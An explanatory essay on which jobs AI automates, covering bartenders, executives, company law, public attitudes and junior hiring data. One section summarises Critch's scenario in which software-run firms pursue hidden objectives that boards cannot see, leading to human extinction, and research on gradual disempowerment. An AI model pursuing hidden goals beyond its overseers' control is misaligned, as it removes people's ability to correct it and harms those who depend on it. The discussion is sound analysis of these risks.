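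The experiments tested how people want companies to make products, so applying them to bars takes some guesswork. Customers probably care more about who makes an invented cocktail on an anniversary than who pours a beer at an airport, because the cocktail is more symbolic. *Robot Bartenders on Board!* also reports that some cruise passengers missed talking to a bartender. Conversation differs from mixing drinks because a machine that said the same words as a bartender might still not give those passengers what they wanted.

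It is less clear how much extra customers will pay for a human bartender. Royal Caribbean charged the same for robot-made and human-made drinks, and many passengers had already bought unlimited drinks packages, so its prices don't show whether customers would pay more for either. Tips are also a poor measure, because customers tip partly out of custom and the Bionic Bar added a gratuity automatically.

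The premium customers pay for a human bartender may not need to be large. A bartender on the median wage earns about $16.50 an hour. At 30 drinks an hour, that is 55 cents a drink, or 4 percent of the price of a $14 cocktail. If customers will pay that much more, a bar has no reason to switch to a machine, even a free one. At five drinks an hour, the premium would have to be $3.30. Machines are therefore more likely to replace bartenders in quiet places, such as hotel lobbies late at night.

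### Bartenders, plumbers, care workers and drivers

Employment figures show no sign that robots are displacing bartenders. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer than 600,000 bartenders in the United States in 2014, when the first Bionic Bar opened, and roughly 750,000 ten years later. It expects bartending employment to grow by about 6 percent from 2024 to 2034, about twice as fast as employment overall. Growth in eating and drinking out could hide some automation, since a bar with self-service taps might have hired more people without them. The forecast relies largely on past trends, so it could miss the effect of robots that improve as quickly as Playground describes.

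Bartenders still earn about a third less than the median for all occupations, which helps protect their jobs because an employer saves less by buying a machine to replace them. Their work is also physical, which makes the machine harder to build. Telemarketers are protected only by low pay, which helps little when the software costs almost nothing.

Plumbers are in the opposite position. Their median pay was about $63,000 in May 2024, so a robot plumber would save customers a lot of money. But plumbers work in cramped spaces on pipes installed decades ago by someone else, and every old house is different. Home health and personal care aides, who earn about $35,000, are protected by both low pay and difficult work. They lift and wash frail people who may be frightened or confused, and a mistake can injure someone, whereas a bartender's mistake usually just wastes a drink.

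Driving shows that physical work can lose its protection from automation. It demands quick perception, but roads have written rules, companies can map them in advance, and the software only has to control the steering, brakes and accelerator. Once Waymo had automated driving, its taxis needed nobody at the wheel. Bartending has no single task whose automation would remove the need for a worker. A robot that could handle glasses as well as a person would take over much of the cleaning and stocking, but the bar would still need someone to refuse a drunk customer another drink.

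## Does high pay make a job a target for automation?

High pay gives an employer a reason to automate a job, but the number of people doing the same work often matters more. Between 1980 and 2016, automation in the United States affected workers who earned more than similar people elsewhere, but mostly in factories and clerical offices and seldom in senior management. The pay of the workers who remain depends on which tasks the employer automates and whether it can separate them from the rest of the job.

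### When automation pays

An employer gains from automation when it saves more in wages than the machine costs:

share of work automated × annual wage × workers × years > development cost + (annual running cost × years)

The table shows how much would be saved in one year in three occupations if software could take over a quarter of each job. The figures for chief executives and bartenders are official American ones for May 2025, from the pages *Chief Executive Salary* and *Bartender Salary* on the pay site Wagedex. The figures for developers are rounded official ones from a year earlier.

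| Occupation | Jobs | Mean annual pay | Saving per worker | Saving across the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 204,350 | $269,630 | $67,400 | $14 billion |
| Software developers | 1.65 million | $145,000 | $36,000 | $60 billion |
| Bartenders | 756,390 | $40,790 | $10,200 | $8 billion |

Automating a quarter of the job saves more per person for chief executives than for developers. But there are eight times as many developers, so automating a quarter of their work saves over four times as much in total. Total pay can also be higher in a low-paid occupation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the United States has 3.9 million fast-food and counter workers, who earn $32,150 on average. Together they earn about $125 billion a year, compared with $55 billion for chief executives.

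The equal shares in the table probably overstate the case for automating executives. Replacing them with the exposure scores would give a saving of about $126,000 per developer and $122,000 per chief executive. Both figures are upper limits, because exposure includes tasks that software only speeds up.

A single employer also saves on pay only when it can cut whole jobs. Suppose a company has one chief executive and 200 developers, and software takes over a quarter of each person's work for five years. The company could manage with 50 fewer developers and save $36 million. It would save nothing on the chief executive, because it would still need one. If software could do the chief executive's whole job, the company would save only about $1.3 million.

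*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes its engineering costs from a case study of a custom AI system that cost $1.765 million to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, or nearly $3 million over five years. At this price, the company would save money by automating the developers' work, but not by replacing an average chief executive. A bar with four bartenders would also lose money on a custom system, because it could save one post, worth about $204,000 over five years. At the largest corporations, the system would cost much less than the chief executive, who may receive $20 million a year in salary and shares, or $100 million over five years.

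These calculations assume that each employer pays for its own system. With a general-purpose model, an AI company can spread the development cost over many occupations. American management occupations employ 11.1 million people at an average of $145,260 a year, so a model that did one percent of their work would save about $16 billion a year. One percent of chief executives' work is worth only about $550 million. Few companies would develop a model just to replace chief executives, but once one exists for managers, accountants and programmers, using it for chief executives' work too costs little extra.

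An employer then pays only to adapt the model and run it. Suppose running it costs $50 for the work a person does in an hour. The model is cheaper than the median chief executive, at $102.88 an hour, but not the median bartender, at $16.51. If the cost falls to $1, the model is cheaper than both on any task it can do, and the difference in their pay hardly matters. High pay therefore makes a job a target mainly while machines are expensive. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues similarly in *How not to lose your job to AI* that while computing power is scarce, companies may reserve it for their most valuable work, such as research, which would delay the automation of lower-paid jobs.

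### What it cost to automate looking

Svanberg and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to computer vision, which recognises things in images. They picked out 420 tasks that depend on looking, such as checking products for defects, and surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate a system would have to be to take them over. They then estimated what a system that accurate would cost over five years and compared this with what employers paid people to do the task.

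One of the study's examples is a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking that ingredients are fresh makes up about 6 percent of a baker's duties, so a camera system that did it would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Across American businesses outside farming, firms could profitably automate only 23 percent of vision work, measured by the wages paid for it. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the figure would rise only to 49 percent.

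Wages were only one reason to automate a job. A system costing more than $100 million could be worthwhile if one firm employed many well-paid workers who had few other tasks, while even $1,000 was too much for some low-paid work in small firms.

These estimates used 2022 wages and 2023 computing prices, and an overlapping team has since revised them. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a new cost model in which a firm can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. If every firm builds its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8 percent of the pay for vision work, and only 2.4 percent goes to tasks that firms would automate completely. If all firms doing the same task share one system, the total rises to 99.6 percent, compared with the 2024 estimate of 88 percent for sharing across the whole economy.

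Partial automation is often cheapest because each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part is defective, Li and colleagues estimate that a small system replaces 80 percent of the human work. A model 20 times as large, trained on four times as much data for five times as many steps, replaces only 91 percent. Many employers would do better to automate 80 percent of the work and keep someone for the difficult cases.

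Pay is a poor guide to which workers computer vision could affect. If firms in the same industry shared systems, computer vision could take over 24 percent of the working time of transportation security screeners, 16 percent of orthodontists' and 14 percent of lifeguards'. Orthodontists are among the best-paid workers in the country and lifeguards among the worst-paid, but both spend much of their time looking for problems.

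The vision researchers expected firms to automate first the tasks that were already worth automating, and the rest only when systems became much cheaper or were sold in new ways, according to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. General-purpose models may have shortened the wait, because many can now interpret a photograph without special training. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that such models would replace specialised ones, since no AI company would have pictures of, say, every part that one manufacturer makes. But a manufacturer can now give a general model its catalogue to consult. This approach may be accurate enough for some uses, and it costs far less than $1.765 million.

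### Workers who earn more than they could elsewhere

An employer deciding whether to automate a job considers the wage it actually pays. That wage may include a rent, meaning pay above what the worker could earn elsewhere, because of a union contract, a licence or the employer's wish to keep workers motivated. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that these rents make a job a target for automation.

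Suppose a factory pays a welder $27 an hour, the welder could earn $20 elsewhere, and a robot can do the same work for $24. The factory saves $3 an hour by buying the robot, while the welder loses $7. The economy is $4 an hour worse off, because the robot costs $24 an hour and the welder's time is worth only $20 elsewhere. The factory would have kept the welder if the wage had been $20.

To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and immigrant status. They estimated how much of each group's work was taken over by robots, other machinery and software between 1980 and 2016, then compared changes in pay within each group. According to their theory, all members of a group lose pay when demand for the group falls, and better-paid members also lose their rents, which lower-paid members don't earn.

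For every 10 percentage points of its tasks that a group lost to automation, pay fell by about 16 percent among its lower-paid members but by 25 to 30 percent among those between the 70th and 90th percentiles of pay. The highest-paid members lost only about as much as the lower-paid, perhaps because machines could not do their jobs. The affected groups had also moved out of the kinds of jobs that people seldom quit, which is another sign that they lost rents.

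Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the jobs workers lost to automation had paid about 35 percent more than those workers could earn elsewhere. The estimate falls to 28 percent after allowing for job quality, since some of the extra pay might be compensation for unpleasant conditions. Acemoglu and Restrepo also calculate that replacing workers to avoid this extra pay cancelled out 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. In *Study* (Dizikes, 2026), Acemoglu says that many managers might be happy to lose 1 percent of productivity if profits rose.

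This is good evidence that high pay gives employers a reason to automate, which is one premise of the inversion argument, but much weaker evidence that they start with the best-paid people. The workers who lost most were well paid for their education, age and sex, like a welder in a car plant who earns more than other men without a degree. Groups with postgraduate degrees lost few of their tasks, while groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay range lost 15 to 20 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo also assumed that machines took over only routine tasks, so they could not have detected the automation of executives' work.

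Economists disagree about how much of an executive's pay is rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not count pay for specialised skills as rent, so a salary that is high because few others could do the job would not qualify. A company would still save that salary if a machine could do the work.

Some sources of rent also protect the job from automation. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, the economist Luis Garicano cites notaries in continental Europe, whose work the law requires even where technology makes it unnecessary. Such a rule can raise notaries' pay, which increases the potential saving from automating their work, while preventing anyone from making that saving.

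### Expert and inexpert tasks

After a machine takes over part of a job, the people still doing that job may earn more, as bookkeeping clerks did after 1980, or less, as stock clerks did. Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the effect depends on which tasks are automated. Automating an occupation's inexpert tasks leaves work that fewer people can do, so pay rises and the occupation shrinks. If its expert tasks are automated instead, more people can do the work, so pay falls and the occupation grows.

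Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They judged how much expertise a task required by the words people use to describe it, on the theory that specialised work needs rarer words. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18 percent. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both workers and pay, as people usually expect from automation.

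Satellite navigation has taken over an expert task from many taxi drivers, which is finding the route. To drive a traditional London taxi, applicants have to memorise thousands of streets, which usually takes years and limits the number of drivers. With satellite navigation, almost anyone with a car and a phone can find a good route. Steele and Cruz cite Uber drivers with satellite navigation as an example of technology opening an occupation to less skilled workers. On Autor and Thompson's account, this should increase the number of drivers and lower their pay, even though people still do all the driving. Ride-hailing apps also attracted new passengers, so navigation can explain only part of the growth in driver numbers.

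The same software can help some members of a profession and hurt others. Writing basic code is the most skilled part of a junior software developer's job, but it is routine for a senior developer, whose scarcer skill is deciding what to build and how the parts should fit together. If AI writes the code, the senior developer can spend more time on those decisions and may earn more, while the junior developer loses the task that justified their salary. Employers could then fill junior posts with lower-paid people who can't program, or stop filling those posts.

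Automation can also lower the skill an occupation requires and later raise it. Autor and Thompson note that Amazon's inventory software took over the more skilled parts of warehouse work, which made the jobs easier to enter. Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades. The robots would mostly do the simple physical work, so the remaining jobs could become scarcer, more technical and better paid.

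Some early evidence suggests that generative AI has similar effects. Steele and Cruz describe a 2026 study in which Klein Teeselink and Carey examined job postings in 39 countries. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, wages were slightly higher than expected in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks. The direction fits the theory, but the effect is small, and postings only show what employers offer new staff, so they can't show what happened to people whose jobs disappeared.

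AI's effect on chief executives' pay depends largely on whether analysis is one of their expert tasks. If companies pay them to see things in the figures that others miss, software that does this equally well would let more people compete for the post and should lower its pay. But if other people do the analysis for them, as Herzog argued, AI mainly threatens the staff who write the papers. Chief executives would get those papers faster and more cheaply, and might earn more as a result.

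### Jobs that are hard to split

So far, this section has left out how removing one task from a job can affect the others. Garicano describes a head of engineering at a factory who decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and where to put them. She also negotiates with workers and senior managers, then finds the money and people to carry out the plan. Each of these tasks depends on the others. For example, the best place for a machine depends partly on which layouts the workers will accept, which she learns by talking to them. Garicano argues that even if AI were excellent at most of these tasks, it couldn't walk around the factory and persuade a manager to redesign a production process.

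Automating part of such a job can make the rest more valuable. Suppose a redesign is worth $8,000 to the factory and takes the engineer 20 hours of calculation and 20 hours of discussion. She completes one in a 40-hour week, so she produces $200 an hour. If software does the calculations for $500 per redesign, she can complete two a week, worth $15,000 after paying for the software, or $375 an hour. Other factories might then offer her more money. But if her employer needs only one redesign a week, it will need her for just 20 hours.

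An occupation may therefore survive automation even if some of the people in it lose their jobs. Garicano cites a small study from 2013 in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time looking at scans. They spent the rest talking to patients, training others and advising doctors and nurses. Software that read every scan perfectly would still leave most of a radiologist's job. But if the number of patients stayed the same, a hospital group with 100 radiologists could manage with 64.

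Garicano thinks that people whose work is one clear task are more at risk from automation. As long as someone has to check the AI's output, the AI makes these workers more productive, and they may earn more. Once the AI makes so few mistakes that nobody needs to check it, their work is worth almost nothing. Rising pay in such a job therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the job is safe.

### When the bundle comes apart

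An employer may be able to split even the engineer's job between software and a junior employee, who could walk around the factory with a camera, report what people say and pass on the software's decisions. The café in Stockholm works much like this, with baristas telling the AI manager what it cannot see. The junior employee would need less expertise than the engineer and earn less. The arrangement would probably fail where people argue about the plan, since someone who doesn't understand the machines can't answer an objection or propose a compromise on the spot.

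The remaining part of a job can also disappear because nobody needs it any more. 80,000 Hours gives the example of bank tellers. In the United States, cash machines took over much of the money counting, and the average number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers kept rising. Tellers spent more of their time talking to customers, which machines did badly.

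Teller employment peaked in 2008 and then fell, probably because online banking gave customers less reason to visit a branch. This reduced the need for tellers without requiring a machine that could talk to customers as well as they did.

Something similar could happen to chief executives, who spend most of their week in meetings because employees have to agree on a plan and carry it out. If software replaced most of the staff, chief executives would have far fewer people to persuade, and the part of their job that now protects them from automation would shrink.

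## Do those who decide on automation protect their own jobs?

Senior executives have both the power and a motive to keep software from taking their jobs, but there is little direct evidence that this is why they still have them. The law protects company directors more clearly because it requires at least some of them to be human, though it seldom stops them from approving whatever software recommends. Owners and rival firms could get round both kinds of protection if software became good enough at the work.

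### Executives who approve their own replacements

Weatherby observed in The Ideas Letter that firms seem to stop automating just below the C-suite. One explanation is that executives decide what to automate and leave out their own jobs.

Their incentives depend partly on how much of the company they own. Suppose software costing $200,000 a year could replace a chief executive who costs $1.2 million, saving the company $1 million a year. A chief executive with 1 percent of the shares would lose the job and gain about $10,000 a year, while an outside investor with 30 percent would gain $300,000 a year and lose nothing. A founder who ran the company and owned all of it would get the lost salary back as profit, so the founder would be $200,000 a year worse off, the price of the software, but would have the working week free.

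Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School use the term "self-disruptive technology" for software that helps a firm but weakens the person who has to approve it. *The Manager's AI Dilemma*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes how such software can reduce a manager's job from deciding to monitoring, move decisions to another team or an algorithm, or lead to a loss of staff or budget. For example, a procurement manager might delay a cost-cutting tool because it would centralise decisions the manager used to make. Narayandas and Zhang suggest winning such managers over with a redefined role, a right to override the software and a credible promise of other work.

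This is a theory of how managers might behave, and Narayandas and Zhang did not measure how often managers act this way. There is firmer evidence that chief executives affect adoption. Among S&P 1500 companies between 2010 and 2018, those with politically conservative chief executives were significantly less likely to adopt AI. But that result is about executives' general outlook, not their wish to keep their jobs.

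Surveys of employers' plans also leave open whether executives protect their own jobs. In the World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report 2025, employers expected some of the largest job losses among cashiers, administrative assistants and executive secretaries. This would be expected if executives were protecting themselves, but also if they were automating the easiest work, since executive secretaries are more exposed to automation than chief executives.

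However, Babina and colleagues found that department heads and executives became a smaller share of the workforce when companies invested in AI. Authority over other people's jobs did not protect them as a group, though it may still protect the chief executive, whom only the board can dismiss.

A better test would compare chief executives whose work is equally automatable but who have different stakes in the outcome. If power matters most, founders who own their companies should automate more of their own work than hired executives, because owners keep the savings.

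### What the law reserves for people

Company law gives directors a protection that does not depend on their own choices. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires every board member to be "a natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. The business must be managed "by or under the direction of" the board, so directors can leave daily management to others, and the section does not require a chief executive to be human. Nevada goes further and requires both directors and officers to be natural persons.

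British law requires less. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, a company needs at least one human director, and other legal persons, including companies, can fill the remaining seats. An AI system cannot, because it is not a legal person. *Companies Act 2006, Section 156A* would allow only natural persons as directors, but governments did not bring it into force for years after Parliament passed it in 2015.

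The table shows what these and some related rules leave to a person.

| Rule | What a person must do | What software may do |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware company law | Sit on the board and vote | Advise the board and manage under its direction |
| British company law | Hold at least one director's post | Advise the directors |
| Nevada company law | Hold every director's and officer's post | Advise whoever holds the post |
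| US securities law | Certify a listed company's financial reports, as chief executive or finance chief | Prepare the reports |
| Medical licensing | Make most diagnoses and prescribe most drugs | Read scans, suggest diagnoses and draft notes |
| Legal licensing | Represent clients and sign their court filings | Research and draft |

Directors also have duties that they cannot hand to software. In Delaware they owe the company care and loyalty, and in Britain they must exercise independent judgment. A director who breaks these duties may have to pay damages, although Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying for mere carelessness. An American chief executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison. Software cannot pay damages or go to prison, so these penalties work only if a person is responsible.

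But a law requiring directors to be natural persons does not stop them from following software's advice every time. Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from officers and suitable experts. Its statute does not mention AI, but an officer can adopt the software's analysis and present it to the board. The directors would still have to show that they had considered it.

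A signature doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked a document, even when the signer is responsible for it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Checking is harder when there are many decisions to approve. A manager who spends 40 hours a week approving 400 decisions has six minutes for each.

Regulators can also allow software to do a task reserved for licensed professionals. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the images. Licensing may therefore protect doctors only until regulators trust the software, while changing the rule for company boards would require a change in the law.

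### Chief executives and directors in name

Some companies have announced AI executives and directors. Most public information about these appointments comes from the companies, which stood to gain publicity.

NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, named an AI called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary in 2022. The company said Tang Yu would speed up work and support decisions, but human directors kept control of the group. The same year, the rum brand Dictador gave the title of chief executive to a humanoid robot, Mika, whose duties included identifying possible clients and choosing artists to design bottles. Human executives still made the major decisions, including those about staff.

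In 2024, Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company appointed an AI called Aiden Insight as a board observer, which can follow the discussion and offer analysis but cannot vote. SKAI, the AI on the board of Kazakhstan's wealth fund, can vote, but the human directors can outvote it.

An older system with a weaker legal status may have had more power than any of these. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL was legally only an observer, but the human members agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported it. This amounted to a veto, which any board could give to software, and take back, without a change in the law.

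### Which jobs the public wants people to do

Public opinion might protect some jobs even if employers and the law did not. *Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2025) tested how far people's objections to automation depend on how well AI performs. The study asked 2,357 American adults about ten occupations each, from a list of 940. Respondents first said whether AI should do each job's core tasks, given what it can do now. They then answered again, imagining AI that outperformed people at a much lower cost.

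Automation had majority support in 30 percent of the occupations with current AI and in 58 percent with an imagined, more capable AI, so most objections seem to be about performance. People were much happier for AI to help workers than to replace them, and support for current AI as an assistant was 94 percent, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026).

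Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI for a job is wrong however well it performs. Respondents rated their agreement with seven statements, including that it would feel like a betrayal to learn AI was used in the job. Clergy had the highest average, at 5.91 out of 7, followed by childcare workers at 5.86. File clerks had the lowest, at 2.17. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) explain in *Morally Repugnant AI?* that an occupation counted as repugnant to automate only if the 95 percent confidence interval for its average lay entirely above 4, the midpoint. About 12 percent of occupations met this standard.

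That share depends partly on the size of the survey. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval would extend about 0.6 either side of the average, so an occupation would need to score above 4.6 to qualify. A larger survey would narrow the intervals and probably raise the share above 12 percent, even if opinions stayed the same.

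The occupations whose automation the public resists tend to pay more, so Friis and Riley warn that this resistance could add to economic inequality. They report pay but not prestige, though the two may be closely linked. Enke (2026), in *Market Prices as a Moral Currency*, found that people's respect for occupations closely tracks income, apparently because they use income to judge how much an occupation contributes to society.

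A link between pay and resistance does not show that prestige also predicts resistance. If pay had a correlation of 0.8 with prestige and 0.3 with resistance, the correlation between prestige and resistance could be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.81. The evidence from individual jobs is mixed. Clergy, who have high prestige and below-average pay, rank first for resistance, and poorly paid childcare workers rank second. Biostatisticians are well-paid professionals but scored only 2.54, close to switchboard operators. The most protected jobs seem to involve care, trust or faith, and the public may respect them for the same reasons.

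Executives also have some public support for keeping their jobs. Security Today's *Americans Oppose Replacing Corporate Leaders With AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,180 American adults by the company Watch Chest, in which most opposed replacing C-suite executives with AI but accepted it as a tool for better decisions. Support for replacement generally rose with income, reaching 54.6 percent among people earning $150,000 to $199,999, but people earning $200,000 or more did not follow this pattern. Self-protection by people near the top could explain the exception, but so could other factors, and not everyone with a high income is an executive.

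Such opinions protect a job only if people act on them. Parents who dislike an automated nursery can take their child elsewhere, but few customers know who runs the company that makes their toothpaste, and fewer would change brands because of who runs it. Riley also cautions that people may feel differently once automation is happening. The survey did not ask respondents about their own jobs.

### Owners, new firms and Critch's scenario

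Executives can refuse to automate their own work only while owners allow it. Shareholders elect the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. A new firm does not have to dismiss anyone to automate executive work. One of Herzog's readers suggested that people with business ideas might use AI agents for it from the start, which could produce very valuable companies with hardly any staff.

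How quickly firms run by software would displace other firms depends on how much better they perform. Saving executives' salaries would seldom give them a large enough advantage, since top executives' pay is usually a small share of a large company's costs. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the one run by people grows by 10 percent a year. If the one run by software grows by 12 percent a year, it will take about 38 years to become twice as large as its rival. If it grows by 20 percent, it will take about eight years.

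In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagines where this competition might lead. In his story, technology companies sell "management assistant" software that analyses a firm's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and even settle conflicts, so they automate most of their own jobs. The software spreads to higher levels, sometimes including chief executives, and firms that make little use of it fall behind.

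In the story, the automated firms increasingly trade with one another. One of them develops software that can do engineering, and within a few years software and robots replace nearly all of these firms' human workers. Customers get cheap goods, so regulators find it hard to show that anyone is harmed. Even the boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive, and humanity dies out.

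In Critch's "management first" version, managers are replaced before engineers and manual workers, the same order as in the inversion argument. But he also tells an "engineering first" version that ends the same way. He argues that competition rewards any firm that replaces slow human work with faster software, whichever jobs go first. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result regardless of who carries out each step. The scenario therefore gives a reason to expect executives to lose their protection eventually, but not necessarily before other workers.

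A reader who admired the post objected that it assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel. Executives are better protected if their company has few rivals or if a controlling shareholder likes them. Critch's scenario also needs software that manages better than people do, which the trials in real businesses have not yet shown.

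### What people lose when software decides

Even if customers get cheaper goods, people may lose influence over what companies do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. Workers can strike or leave, and they spend their wages on things they want. Once AI does most of the work, people lose that leverage, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

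Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become better and faster than people at senior decisions too, including those about investment and suppliers. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would then be at a disadvantage and might go out of business. Firms would also have less reason to train people for work they expect to automate. A company that stopped preparing managers for senior posts might have nobody able to take these decisions back from AI ten years later.

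They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. Individual governments might try to prevent this, but companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

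In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticises this account for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, interpret it in conflicting ways and organise against it, as they have with earlier technologies. These conflicts could slow, reverse or redirect automation. Laws that require human directors already limit it in a small way.

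The disagreement is about whether people would oppose automation soon enough and in enough places at once. Jedlička makes a good case that the decline is not inevitable, but does not show that resistance would succeed. Friis and Riley's results suggest that resistance might be limited to some occupations, since for 58 percent of occupations most respondents accepted automation if AI did the work better and more cheaply. However, respondents judged one job at a time, and they might object more strongly to losing most jobs together.

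### Who sets the goals

The objection that Herzog's readers raised, that whoever chooses and adjusts the AI is the real executive, applies to these scenarios as well. Suppose software has to choose between two factory plans. Plan A would earn $10 million a year and cause four injuries, while plan B would earn $7 million and cause one. The software scores each plan as

score = profit in millions − (w × injuries)

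where w is the weight that someone has given to safety. Plan A scores 10 − 4w and plan B scores 7 − w, so the software chooses A if w is below 1 and B if it is above 1. Whoever set w has in effect chosen the factory plan, possibly without ever having heard of it.

In a real company, this person might be a director, a large shareholder or an engineer at the software supplier. The engineer has no duty to the company's shareholders and none of a director's legal responsibilities, which makes it harder to know whom to blame.

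The objection is convincing when the goals are few and someone can see what follows from them. It is weaker for systems that learn their goals from examples. In Critch's story, the companies' stated aim is to maximise production, but their real objectives are hidden in networks of parameters that nobody fully understands. A board could set the official goal without controlling what the software pursues, and it might not notice if most of what it knew about the company came from the same software.

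Even where people keep control, most executives could lose their jobs. For example, a board of ten could set the goals for software that does the work of a dozen senior officers, and the company would no longer need those officers.

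## Whose jobs have been lost so far?

So far, AI seems to have displaced few people from jobs they already held. The clearest losses are among people in their early twenties whom employers would once have hired into occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Experienced workers in those occupations have mostly kept their jobs. Economists disagree about how much of the fall in junior hiring AI has caused, because remote work had spread and interest rates were rising in the same period.

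### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou exposure score.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10 percent. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have reached 110 percent of its starting size instead of 89 percent:

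1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.19

This is a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment rose 6 percent in the whole sample and 4 percent in the most exposed fifth, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

The most exposed fifth of occupations includes high-paid accountants and investment fund managers as well as low-paid receptionists and telemarketers. Chief executives are also in this group, possibly because their payroll category includes chief sustainability officers, but their own exposure score is nearer the middle. Bartenders are in the second-lowest fifth.

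Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which the lab last updated in October 2026, tracks four occupations separately:

| Occupation | Exposure | Workers aged 22–25 since ChatGPT | Older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Highest fifth | Large fall | Modest falls among the next youngest, growth among the rest |
| Customer service representatives | Highest fifth | Marked fall | A fall up to age 30, growth after that |
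| Stock clerks | Second-lowest fifth | Much the same as other ages | Much the same as younger workers |
| Home health aides | Lowest two fifths | Larger gains than other ages | Smaller gains |

Developers earn about three times as much as customer service representatives, yet the two occupations have changed in much the same way. Home health aides earn less than either, and the youngest aides have done best. In these four occupations, exposure is a better guide than pay to how young workers have fared.

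Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the shortfall to hiring. Young workers' chances of leaving or losing their jobs fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others, so a wave of dismissals can't explain the shortfall. Suppose a department has 20 junior analysts, and five leave or are promoted each year. If it hires four replacements a year instead of five, it will have 17 after three years without dismissing anyone. The people it would otherwise have hired lose out, and may never know it.

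How people use AI also seems to matter. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew more slowly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in this automation. The link weakens with age and almost disappears after 40. Employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work. Chief executive is among the occupations where this use is most common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and makes knowledge gained from experience more useful.

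Experience appears to protect workers less in occupations that employ few graduates. Where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, employment in exposed jobs lagged among workers up to age 30, not just the youngest. This may be because an experienced clerk has less knowledge that AI can't supply than an experienced engineer does.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Young workers' employment growth differs by about 18 percentage points between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference. That adjustment may remove the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. It may also remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at what universities teach.

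The ADP sample also over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree more closely for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, so the evidence is strongest for these industries, which employ many of the best-paid office workers.

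### Junior and senior staff at firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores describe occupations, so they can't distinguish firms that use AI from firms that don't. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for firms that had advertised a job building generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 American firms had done so. The researchers then used LinkedIn profiles to count junior and senior staff at each firm from 2015 onwards.

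Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Within six quarters, it then fell by about 9 percent at adopters relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to.

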